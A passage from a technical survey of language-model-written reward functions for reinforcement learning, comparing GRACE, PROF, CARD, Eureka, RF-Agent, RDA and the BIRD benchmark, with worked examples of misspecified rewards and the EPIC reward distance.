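| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

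The programs reached a reported accuracy of 1.0 on every task, but the success of agents trained on them ranged from 0 to 1. The failure at sorting is partly due to the task itself, since agents trained on the task's own reward did no better. But perfect accuracy did not predict the result on the matching-door task, where agents did less than half as well as with the task's own reward.

In a longer version of the paper, Sapora and colleagues describe two typical mistakes. Some programs for the two-door task ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors, and some for the sorting task ignored where it dropped the balls. An untrained agent would rarely open both doors in the wrong order, so the negative examples probably did not contradict these programs. The researchers note that one suitable negative example fixes such a mistake.

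The results were more mixed in MuJoCo, where the state is a list of continuous measurements. The table shows average returns under each task's own reward, with GPT-4o as GRACE's language model.

| Robot | Trained on task's own reward | GRACE | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
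| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE's agents reached between 77% and 97% of the return of agents trained on the task's own reward. On the humanoid, both neural methods did better when they had 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. The search took about 2,000 language model calls per task, so GRACE reduces the number of demonstrations needed without reducing computation.

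The third test used three tasks, such as setting a timer, in the clock app of AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. The researchers gave GRACE 8 to 12 demonstrations per task and took negative examples from other apps. GRACE's reward programs again separated the demonstrations from the negative examples perfectly. During training with these programs, the agent's average success stayed between about 0.68 and 0.72, as it did with the tasks' own rewards. The agent started from a pretrained vision-language model that could already do most of what the tasks required, so this experiment hardly tests the rewards.

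### PROF

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself, for example because mistakes would be expensive. The designer therefore cannot test a reward program by watching what a new policy does in the environment. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking check to choose the program instead.

PROF needs one expert rollout and a collection of unlabelled ones. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of the expert rollout by adding small random errors to the observations and actions. It leaves the last step unchanged, because an error there could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. A good reward function should give the expert rollout at least as much reward as any unlabelled rollout, and more than any noisy copy.

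The system allows a tolerance of 1%, since the collection may contain other good rollouts. If the expert's return is 100, the threshold $\lambda$ is 101. A program's dominance score is then:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unlabelled rollouts with return} \le \lambda}{\text{all unlabelled rollouts}} + \frac{\text{noisy copies with return} < \lambda}{\text{all noisy copies}}\right)$$

In PROF, GPT-4o writes five reward programs from a description of the task. A program scores 0.85 if 90% of the unlabelled rollouts and 80% of the noisy copies fall within the threshold. GPT-4o then compares the programs with the highest and lowest scores, explains why one is better, and uses the explanation to write five more. After one or two rounds of this, PROF picks the program with the highest score, uses it to label every recorded step with a reward, and trains a policy on the labelled data.

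Because of the tolerance, a useless program that gives a reward of 1 at every step can get a perfect score. It gives a 1,000-step expert rollout a return of 1,000, so the threshold is 1,010. If no recording is longer than the expert's, every rollout and every noisy copy falls below that threshold. GPT-4o is unlikely to write such a program after reading a task description, but the example suggests that much of PROF's information about the task comes from the prompt, not the ranking.

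Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a collection of recordings for offline learning. On its scoring scale, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. They compared PROF with SEABO, which rewards each step based on its distance from the nearest step in the expert rollout.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | SEABO | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 9 datasets | 76.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
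| Steering an "ant" through mazes, 6 datasets | 63.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

On a third group, in which a robot hand manipulates objects, PROF improved on the task's own reward by 102% and SEABO by 52%. PROF's lead over SEABO in the table is small, and the researchers searched for a program only once per task, repeating only the policy training. The results therefore do not show how much the search depends on luck. The researchers also chose the expert rollout by its return under the original reward, which a designer without a reward could not do.

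PROF keeps every program it has written and returns the one with the highest score, so that score can only stay the same or rise with extra rounds. But the policies got worse after one round on the walking tasks and after two on the mazes and the robot hand, so past that point a higher score no longer meant a better reward. Sun and colleagues suggest that further rounds add little information and risk reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a flaw in the program.

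### CARD

An earlier system with the same lead author uses a ranking check to decide which programs are worth training on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, call it CARD. GPT-4 writes one program, the system trains an agent on it, and the environment labels each of the agent's rollouts as a success or a failure. After GPT-4 revises the program, CARD recalculates the reward of every stored rollout. A program is order-preserving if the worst success beats the best failure:

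$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar r(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar r(\tau)$$

Here $\bar r(\tau)$ is the average reward per step. In practice, CARD accepts a program if it orders at least about 80% of the rollouts correctly. Otherwise, CARD skips training and shows GPT-4 a failed rollout that received more reward than a successful one.

CARD uses averages because an episode often ends as soon as the agent succeeds, which gives failures more steps to collect reward. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose a success takes 50 steps and earns 2 per step, while a failure lasts 200 steps and earns 1 per step. The program passes the check, yet the failure totals 200 and the success 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the failure's total is still higher, about 87 compared with 79, so an agent would learn to put off finishing.

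Sun and colleagues tested CARD on six Meta-World and six ManiSkill2 tasks, with two revisions per task. On 10 of the 12, its policies roughly matched or beat those trained on the reference reward, including three where they were clearly better. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the ranking feedback on three of the Meta-World tasks.

In this set-up, the check can skip at most one training run per task, because CARD always trains on the first program and trains on the last one to get the final policy. One run took half an hour on the Meta-World tasks and up to 4.1 hours on ManiSkill2, for pushing a chair. Most of CARD's saving over Eureka comes from generating fewer programs, three in total instead of 96. CARD uses about 14,000 tokens, compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

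The paper's example of a failed check, for lifting a cube, appears to contain an error. Under one revised program, a successful rollout averaged −1.64 per step and a failed one −0.17, so CARD skipped training. GPT-4 then halved the penalties for distance and large actions, raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10, and left the grasp bonus unchanged. The successful rollout's total penalty fell by exactly half, from −170.08 to −85.04. This could happen only if the rollout received no reward for lifting or grasping under either program, which makes no sense for a successful lift. Either the success label was wrong or the system did not recalculate the stored rewards properly. GPT-4's analysis missed this and described a lifting reward near the end of the rollout. Errors like this could make the check reject good programs.

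### A perfect ranking with the wrong optimum

Even with correct labels, a program can rank every stored rollout correctly and still train a bad policy. Suppose the designer wants the cube to be as close as possible to the marker, which is 30 cm above the cube's starting position. If $h$ is the cube's height above that position in centimetres, the intended reward is $-|h - 30|$, but the language model mistakenly writes $h - 30$. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rollout below holds the cube at one height throughout.

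| Rollout | Height | Intended reward per step | Program's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: arm never lifts the cube | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Stored: arm lifts it halfway | 15 | −15 | −15 |
| Stored: arm stops just short | 27 | −3 | −3 |
| Stored: expert | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Not stored: arm at full stretch | 70 | −40 | +40 |

The program ranks all six pairs of stored rollouts correctly, so its trajectory alignment coefficient is 1, the highest possible value. It also gives every stored rollout exactly the intended reward, because none of them raises the cube above the marker. More rollouts of this kind would not reveal the mistake. But training optimizes for the highest reward, which this program gives for raising the cube as high as the arm can reach. The resulting policy is worse, by the designer's measure, than one that never lifts the cube.

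Adding that policy's rollout to the collection exposes the error. The program now gets four of the ten pairs wrong, and its coefficient falls to 0.2. GRACE's third step adds rollouts this way, but the system must first train an agent to produce them.

### The same gap in learned rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a real case of almost the same mistake. Tien, He and colleagues trained neural reward models on about 52,000 comparisons per task, labeled using a known true reward. In one task, a simulated robot fed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training rollouts approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

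| Task | Correctly ranked unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm did not cause the failure. On the reaching task, under the learned reward, the bad policy earned 45.0 and a policy trained on the true reward earned only 3.4. The bad policy folded the arm and spun it very fast, behavior that the training data had hardly covered.

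Reward programs may be less prone to this, because they usually depend on a few named variables. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, the policy performed much better. A person reading the code might also notice a missing absolute value, which the ranking check would miss.

How a reward ranks rollouts is also a poor guide to whether an agent can learn from it. The sparse reward for the cube ranks every success above every failure, yet an untrained arm learns nothing from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who judged EARS by ranking alone, argue that a ranking test covers all kinds of rollouts, while a test of the trained policy covers only those with the highest reward. That makes ranking a reasonable measure of semantic match, but only the rollouts with the highest reward matter for predicting what an agent will do.

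The check can still help people who tune rewards by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see the reward their weights gave each clip in a set of pairs, and which clip an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and the figures for the five are consistent with one complete success and four complete failures. Even so, the coefficient seems to have helped people who already had the data it summarizes.

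Work on text models gives some idea of which pairs to test on, although its results may not carry over to control tasks. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models for chatbots and treated each in turn as the true reward. When the other models were used to pick one of several chatbot responses, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the final responses. The correlation was 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which can move the chatbot further from its original responses. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies.

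Accuracy on test pairs best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when the pairs compared a very good response with a middling one. GRACE starts with much easier comparisons, between an expert and a random agent. If this finding also holds for robots, a designer would learn more from a few near misses, such as an arm that lifts the cube slightly past the marker.

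## Revising the reward after training, and which revisions help

Checks on stored rollouts can reject some bad reward programs with little compute, but training a policy on a program is still the surest test of it. Most systems train policies on several programs, keep the program that did best, and tell the language model how training went so that it can write a better version. Researchers have added many refinements to this loop since 2023, but a large comparison from October 2026 suggests that most of them make little difference.

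### Eureka's loop

Eureka set the pattern that later systems follow. One search repeats these steps five times:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each program and calculates its benchmark score.
3. The program whose policy has the highest score wins the round.
4. A script summarises how each of the winner's reward terms changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning program and the summary, and its next 16 programs are attempts to improve on it.

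Ma and colleagues ran five such searches per task, which makes 400 programs, and kept the one with the highest score.

Step 3 matters a lot because a single prompt can produce both very good and very bad programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a recent round of Eureka on a button-pressing task for a robot arm. The eight programs in that round led to success rates from 0% to 89%.

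The benchmark score identifies the best program but doesn't show what to change in it, which is the purpose of the summary. Suppose the cube program from earlier leads to a policy that never lifts the cube. The summary might contain these average values per step:

| | Start of training | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach term (at most 1) | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Lift term (at most 2) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
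| Hold term (at most 5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is zero, as it would be if the arm never moved, but the reach term shows that the arm goes to the cube and stays there, so the missing step is the grip. GPT-4 could add a term for closing the fingers around the cube and leave the reach term unchanged.

Eureka's prompt also gives GPT-4 rules for reading the summary. One, which also appears in ICPL's prompt, covers terms that don't change. Another is to shrink any term that is much larger than the others. A third is to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero, which in this example would throw away a working reach term.

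### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks in Isaac Gym, 20 of which involve a pair of robot hands. They compared it with the reference rewards on this scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{reference} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Each quantity on the right is the benchmark score of policies trained on that kind of reward, and "sparse" means using the benchmark score itself as the reward. A value of 1 means the reward does as well as the reference reward, and 0 means it does no better than the sparse one.

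Eureka matched or beat the reference reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), and the average improvement was 52%. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme tasks could not dominate the average.

The benchmark's makers had tuned the learning algorithm to work well with the reference rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose among hundreds of programs using the same benchmark score that decided the final result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can find rewards that raise a known score, but much weaker evidence that it can do well on tasks for which nobody has written down a score.

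Two further tests suggested that the revisions helped. When the feedback summary left out the reward terms, the average score on the nine standard Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also beat a single batch of 32, so GPT-4 gained more from the feedback than it would have from extra attempts alone.

A better reward was not always enough. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. A policy trained from scratch on spinning could not complete one cycle. A policy first trained with the same reward to turn the pen to random positions, and then trained further on spinning, completed many cycles in a row.

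### Tree search

Eureka keeps only the best program from the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every program in a tree, where each program branches off the one it revises, so the system can return to an older program if the newer ones perform poorly.

To decide which branch to extend, RF-Agent moves down the tree from the top and at each level picks the program with the highest value of:

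$$\hat{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

$\hat{Q}$ is roughly the best benchmark score found so far on that branch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N$ counts how often the search has visited the branch, so the square root is large for branches it has hardly tried. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the program is to produce an expert policy. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on.

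Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. One branch has a score of 0.9 after ten visits, and another has 0.3 after one. If we ignore $v$, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives them values of 1.29 and 1.53, so the search explores the lower-scoring branch. When $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.1, the values are 0.98 and 0.55, and the search returns to the higher-scoring one.

RF-Agent then prompts the language model to revise the program in one of five ways: change its structure, change only its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring programs, reason about the whole series of revisions that led to it, or write something deliberately different.

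Gao and colleagues compared the system with Eureka and an automatic version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks. Each method could write up to 80 programs. Scores are on Eureka's scale, without its limit of 3. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for each task and excludes the task in which an arm opens a cabinet.

| Language model | Method | Average score | Average without the cabinet |
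|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | REvolve | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task distorts the averages because the reference reward succeeded only 11% of the time and the sparse reward 4%. A gain of seven percentage points therefore counts as a full point, and RF-Agent's 79% success rate with GPT-4o counts as nearly 11. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent still leads, but its lead over Eureka with GPT-4o is modest. The printed average of 0.67 for REvolve seems to be a mistake, since its results for the individual tasks average about 1.06.

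An independent rerun makes even this lead doubtful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, ran Eureka and RF-Agent with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 80 training runs each. RF-Agent scored 2.63 and Eureka 2.14 on the same seven tasks, but without the cabinet task, Eureka led 1.64 to 1.49. On ten tasks with two robot hands, the two methods had almost the same average success rates, 65% and 66%.

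Liu and colleagues' own system stores individual reward terms for reuse and returns to the previous set when a round of revisions makes the policies clearly worse. It had the highest average on both groups of tasks, but its lead on the Isaac Gym tasks also came entirely from the cabinet task. On the other six, it averaged 1.56, slightly below Eureka.

### A judge that watches each part of the task

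Numerical summaries can miss problems that are obvious in a video. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the benchmark score with a vision-language judge. The system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of every policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score. RDA selects the reward program with the highest average score in each round, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise that program and the list of subtasks.

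In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package and push it to a target. An early policy leaned its torso against the package, and GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on it a score of 0.5. In its revision, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the package by:

$$\min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure how well each hand touches the package. If one hand scores 0.5 and the other 0, the average is 0.25 but the minimum is 0, so pushing with one hand earns nothing under the minimum.

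The policy reached full success on this task within the first two rounds, but its alignment rating, which measures how well it followed the instruction, was only 0.30. The rating rose to 0.68 by the end of the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy. The success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search after the first success.

| Tasks | Method | Alignment rating | Success rate |
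|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, 12 tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill, 12 tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench, 4 tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench, 4 tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate alignment from the final videos. RDA selected programs using a similar model's assessments of videos, so any flaws that both models miss would inflate the alignment ratings.

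Most of the benefit came from video analysis. It was added to a version of Eureka that continued training from the previous best policy, and tested on the package task and one in which an arm plugs in a charger. Alignment rose from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Also splitting the task into subtasks raised success to 1.00 but barely changed alignment. These figures come from only two tasks, with three random seeds each.

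### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own tasks, language model and training budget, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced the BIRD benchmark to solve this problem. BIRD breaks every method into a list of settings for one shared loop, such as how many programs to write per round and how to choose among them. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it.

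The researchers compared six published methods. Five were mentioned above, and the sixth, R\*, extends Eureka by inserting terms from old programs into new ones and tuning their constants.

| Method | Starting point for new programs | What ranks the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Best program of the last round | Automatic score |
| R\* | As Eureka, plus stored terms | Automatic score |
| RF-Agent | A promising branch of a tree | Automatic score |
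| REvolve | A population of programs | Automatic score |
| RDA | Best program of the last round | Vision-language judge |
| CARD | The latest program | Nothing |

The 21 tasks consist of ten from Meta-World, five in MuJoCo, two from HumanoidBench, and four from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding a person or scratching an itch. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight programs, except in CARD, where each search trained only four. The researchers ran each method five or ten times on each task they tested it on, because a single search can do well by chance.

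The automatic score was the success rate on Meta-World and the return under the reference reward elsewhere. Methods that used this score could therefore select programs on Meta-World by the same measure used to evaluate them.

REvolve did best overall, and only RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but the gap was smaller than the researchers expected, given that CARD had a tenth of the training. RDA's results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, perhaps because images don't show everything that determines success in those tasks.

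Extra rounds also brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most reward programs are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mostly adjusts the weights. The Gran Turismo programs fit this explanation, since they had nearly the same terms but different weights.

### Thirty design choices

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the researchers tested 30 design choices one at a time. They switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied, and ran nine tasks with five random seeds. They measured the effect of a choice as:

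$$\Delta = \frac{\text{score with the choice} - \text{score without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the score without it}}$$

If a method normally scores 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a design choice raises the score to 0.60, then $\Delta$ is 0.5.

Only four choices clearly helped:

- Grade the checkpoint of the policy that earned the most under its own reward program. Policies sometimes get worse late in training, so grading the last checkpoint can make a good program look bad.
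- Summarise the feedback before giving it to the language model.
- Use task success to rank the policies.
- Show the language model the last four turns of the conversation, where Eureka keeps only the latest program and its summary.

With 30 tests at the 95% level, about one choice would probably appear to help even if none did, so one of these four may be a fluke. The first is particularly useful when a person judges the policies, because it requires no benchmark score, but ranking by task success requires a definition of success.

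The other 26 choices had small or uncertain effects. They include writing tips in the prompt, the environment's source code, feedback on each reward term, and starting from the previous best policy. The result for feedback on reward terms is surprising because Eureka performed 28.6% worse without it. Claude Opus 5 may benefit less from this feedback than GPT-4 did in 2023, or the effect may vary too much between tasks to detect with only nine.

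Dividing programs among islands, REvolve's most distinctive feature, didn't clearly help the other methods either, so REvolve's lead must come from something else or from a combination of features whose effect doesn't appear when each is tested alone. REvolve also differs from Eureka in how it describes the environment and in which old programs it shows the model.

### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 versions on four difficult Meta-World tasks and changed one choice, or one related group, at a time. The final version, ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 in success rate on those tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. It adds five choices to RDA:

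- The language model describes its design before it writes the code.
- The system grades the checkpoint with the highest return under its own reward.
- The judge gives scores on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees the state of the simulator along with the images.
- The current best program stays in place until another beats it.

A second recipe, ERA-S, is the same except that the reference reward, instead of the judge, ranks the policies. The researchers didn't tune ERA-S.

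On the 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, but the paper does not claim as clear a lead for ERA-U. One of the older methods had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks where the methods differed.

ERA-U's strong result is encouraging for tasks without a benchmark score, because its search never uses one. But the researchers used success rates to choose between the 24 versions, so the method's design still relied partly on a benchmark.

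It is harder to tell which of the five additions caused the improvement. Just before the last change, the best version without demonstrations was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. The researchers then added the checkpoint rule, but also turned off early stopping and raised the number of policies per search to 40, so the extra training may have caused part of the final jump.

Many of the 24 versions also checked, before training, that each program gave an expert's rollouts more reward than a random policy's. The check rejected none of roughly 600 programs. At least on these tasks, a current model rarely makes mistakes that such an easy comparison would catch.

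### Many first attempts or many revisions

A designer who can train 80 policies could train them all in one round, each on a different first-draft reward program, or start with one program and revise it 79 times. The researchers used Eureka to compare several ways of dividing 80 programs into rounds on the ten Meta-World tasks.

With only 16 programs, how they were divided into rounds made no difference on seven of the ten tasks. On three of the harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, and feedback helped.

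Even this advantage disappeared with all 80 programs, when a single batch of 80 with no feedback did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Starting with large rounds and finishing with small ones, or the reverse, also changed the average success rate by no more than about 0.03. On the hardest tasks the margins of error were close to 0.1, so a modest benefit from feedback is still possible.

A simple calculation shows how a large batch can make feedback unnecessary. Suppose each first attempt has a 5% chance of being a good program, independently of the others. The chance of at least one good program is:

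$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.95^{80} \approx 98\%$$

Feedback could help a lot with 16 attempts but hardly at all with 80. On a much harder task, the chance of finding a good program might be 0.1% per attempt, and even 80 attempts would then find one only about 8% of the time.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If revision works by correcting mistakes, one might expect the programs to become more like the reference reward each round. To test this, the researchers needed a measure of how different two reward functions are. Comparing reward values directly would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the values but not the best policy.

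Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a measure that ignores both kinds of change, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward function $R$ with an adjusted version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are random states, $A$ is a random action, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. The adjustment removes any shaping. If $R$ contains shaping with potential $\Phi$, the first term on the right includes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The first two terms in the brackets contribute $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $+\Phi(s)$, which cancel it. The remaining parts depend only on the average potential and cancel each other.

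The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The researchers measured how far the best program of each round was from the reference reward for Eureka, RDA, CARD and the automatic version of the Gran Turismo method. The average distance was 0.2 to 0.3 on Meta-World, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 in MuJoCo, compared with 0.74. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and 0.45 to about 0.6, so the programs resembled the reference rewards fairly closely from the start. The benchmarks are public, so the language model may have seen some of their reward code in training.

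Revision did not make the programs more similar. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. In MuJoCo, only CARD's programs moved closer on average, mainly because some of its first attempts were almost as far away as random rewards. Distance also did not predict which programs led to good policies. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 in MuJoCo.

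### Why a closer reward did not mean a better policy

By design, the EPIC distance between two rewards does not reflect how easy either is to learn from. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, the distance between a sparse reward and a dense, shaped version of it is exactly 0, although an agent may learn from one and not the other. A revision that makes a reward easier to learn from can therefore leave its distance from another reward unchanged.

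A reward can work better despite being further from the designer's goal, as the thirst penalty did for Singh and colleagues' hungry agent. The reference rewards also come from just one group of designers trying to make the tasks learnable, so there is no particular reason to expect a search to end up at them.

EPIC also doesn't account for how the environment behaves. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that have the same best policy when the agent always moves where it intends, but different best policies when it can slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases. Many of the distances in BIRD are about this size, so some of them may reflect differences that have no effect on the task.

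The choice of transitions probably matters too. The researchers sampled them from a policy that was already good at the task. An untrained arm spends its time in other states, and the rewards it gets there determine whether it learns anything. Gleave and colleagues warned against samples this narrow. They built a reward that was correct almost everywhere but was higher at a distant point than at the real goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's rollouts and 0.40 when random rollouts were mixed in. Agents trained on this reward did very badly.

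In Gleave and colleagues' own maze experiment, EPIC distance did predict success, but the good rewards had distances below 0.07 and the bad ones above 0.5, measured on random rollouts. Most of BIRD's programs fall between these values, where EPIC may not distinguish better rewards from worse ones.

The theory does not promise more than this. Gleave and colleagues proved that if an agent follows the best policy for reward $R_B$ instead of the best policy for $R_A$, it loses at most this much return under $R_A$:

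$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the sample misses places that the best policies visit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 0.2$, the limit is at least 320 times the typical reward. An agent that earned the typical reward at every step would have a return of only 100 times that reward, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at these distances. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also showed that EPIC gives no such limit under a stricter definition that covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. It proposed measures that account for the environment's behaviour, but BIRD does not use them.

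Policies can also improve from round to round even if the average reward program does not. Each round adds eight more attempts, and when a system keeps the best result so far, that result can only improve or stay the same. RDA also continues training from its previous best policy, which gives later programs an advantage unrelated to their code.

### A comparison without people

BIRD does not measure the value of human feedback. The researchers ran REvolve with the automatic score in place of people's choices and comments, and with three islands and five generations instead of 13 islands and seven generations. REvolve's good result is therefore evidence for its search method, but not that people's choices helped. The comparison did not include ROSETTA, ICPL or the interactive version of Text2Reward. Two of the researchers rated videos of finished policies, but no search used their ratings.

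Findings based on an automatic score apply only partly to a person with a goal of their own. An automatic score is consistent and easy to repeat, so 80 first attempts may be as good as ten rounds of revision. But a person's comment can add information that a first attempt would reflect only by luck, such as the fact that the cube is fragile, and a larger batch of programs is then no substitute for a revision. Measuring what people add would require an experiment that keeps the loop, the language model and the training budget the same and changes only whether a person or an automatic score judges the policies.

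## Using the same reward in new environments and on real robots

A search like Eureka's chooses a reward program because it worked in one simulated environment with one learning algorithm. A designer may then want to use the result in three other ways, each with a different standard for success: training a policy on the program in a different environment, training one with a different algorithm, or moving the finished policy to a physical robot.

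### What each kind of reuse tests

Retraining in a new environment tests whether the code describes the task in general or only one particular scene. The cube program assumes that the cube's centre starts 2 cm above the table. Suppose someone puts the cube on a 10 cm platform and moves the marker up by the same amount, from 32 cm to 42 cm. With the cube still resting on the platform, the program now calculates:

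$$\text{raised} = \frac{0.12 - 0.02}{0.42 - 0.02} = 0.25$$

The arm therefore earns 0.5 per step from the lift term as soon as it grips the cube, even without lifting it. The policy would probably still learn to bring the cube to the marker because the hold bonus is 5 per step, but a misplaced constant could cause worse behavior in a program where no other term outweighs it.

Changing the learning algorithm tests optimizability, because the reward's code and meaning stay the same. If a second algorithm fails on a reward that the first learned from easily, the reward probably suited the first algorithm in particular, much as the thirst penalty suited Singh and colleagues' short-lived agent.

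A robot running a trained policy usually does not compute the reward, which was needed only for training. A planner is an exception, because it keeps using the reward as the robot moves. A policy that learned to throw the cube in simulation has transferred perfectly if it throws the real one equally well, whether or not throwing was the intended behaviour. Success on hardware is therefore mainly evidence about the simulator, the sensors and the way the policy was trained. It shows little about the reward beyond the fact that the resulting behaviour did not rely on errors in the simulated physics or on motions that real motors cannot make.

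### The same driving reward in new traffic

Hazra and colleagues tested the first kind of reuse with REvolve's driving rewards. They trained new policies from scratch on the best reward from the search with human feedback, in two environments that the search had not used. One has lanes and a completely different landscape, with about as much traffic as before. The other has more traffic, with several cars actively manoeuvring. Hazra and colleagues did the same with Eureka's reward and the expert-written one, and compared the results with a human driver's.

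An episode ends early if the car crashes or breaks the speed limit. Fitness is the handwritten driving score, which combines factors such as collisions, speed and distance.

| Driver | Fitness, new landscape | Steps driven, of 1,500 | Fitness, heavy traffic | Steps driven, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | over 0.9 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve's reward | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
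| Eureka's reward | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert-written reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

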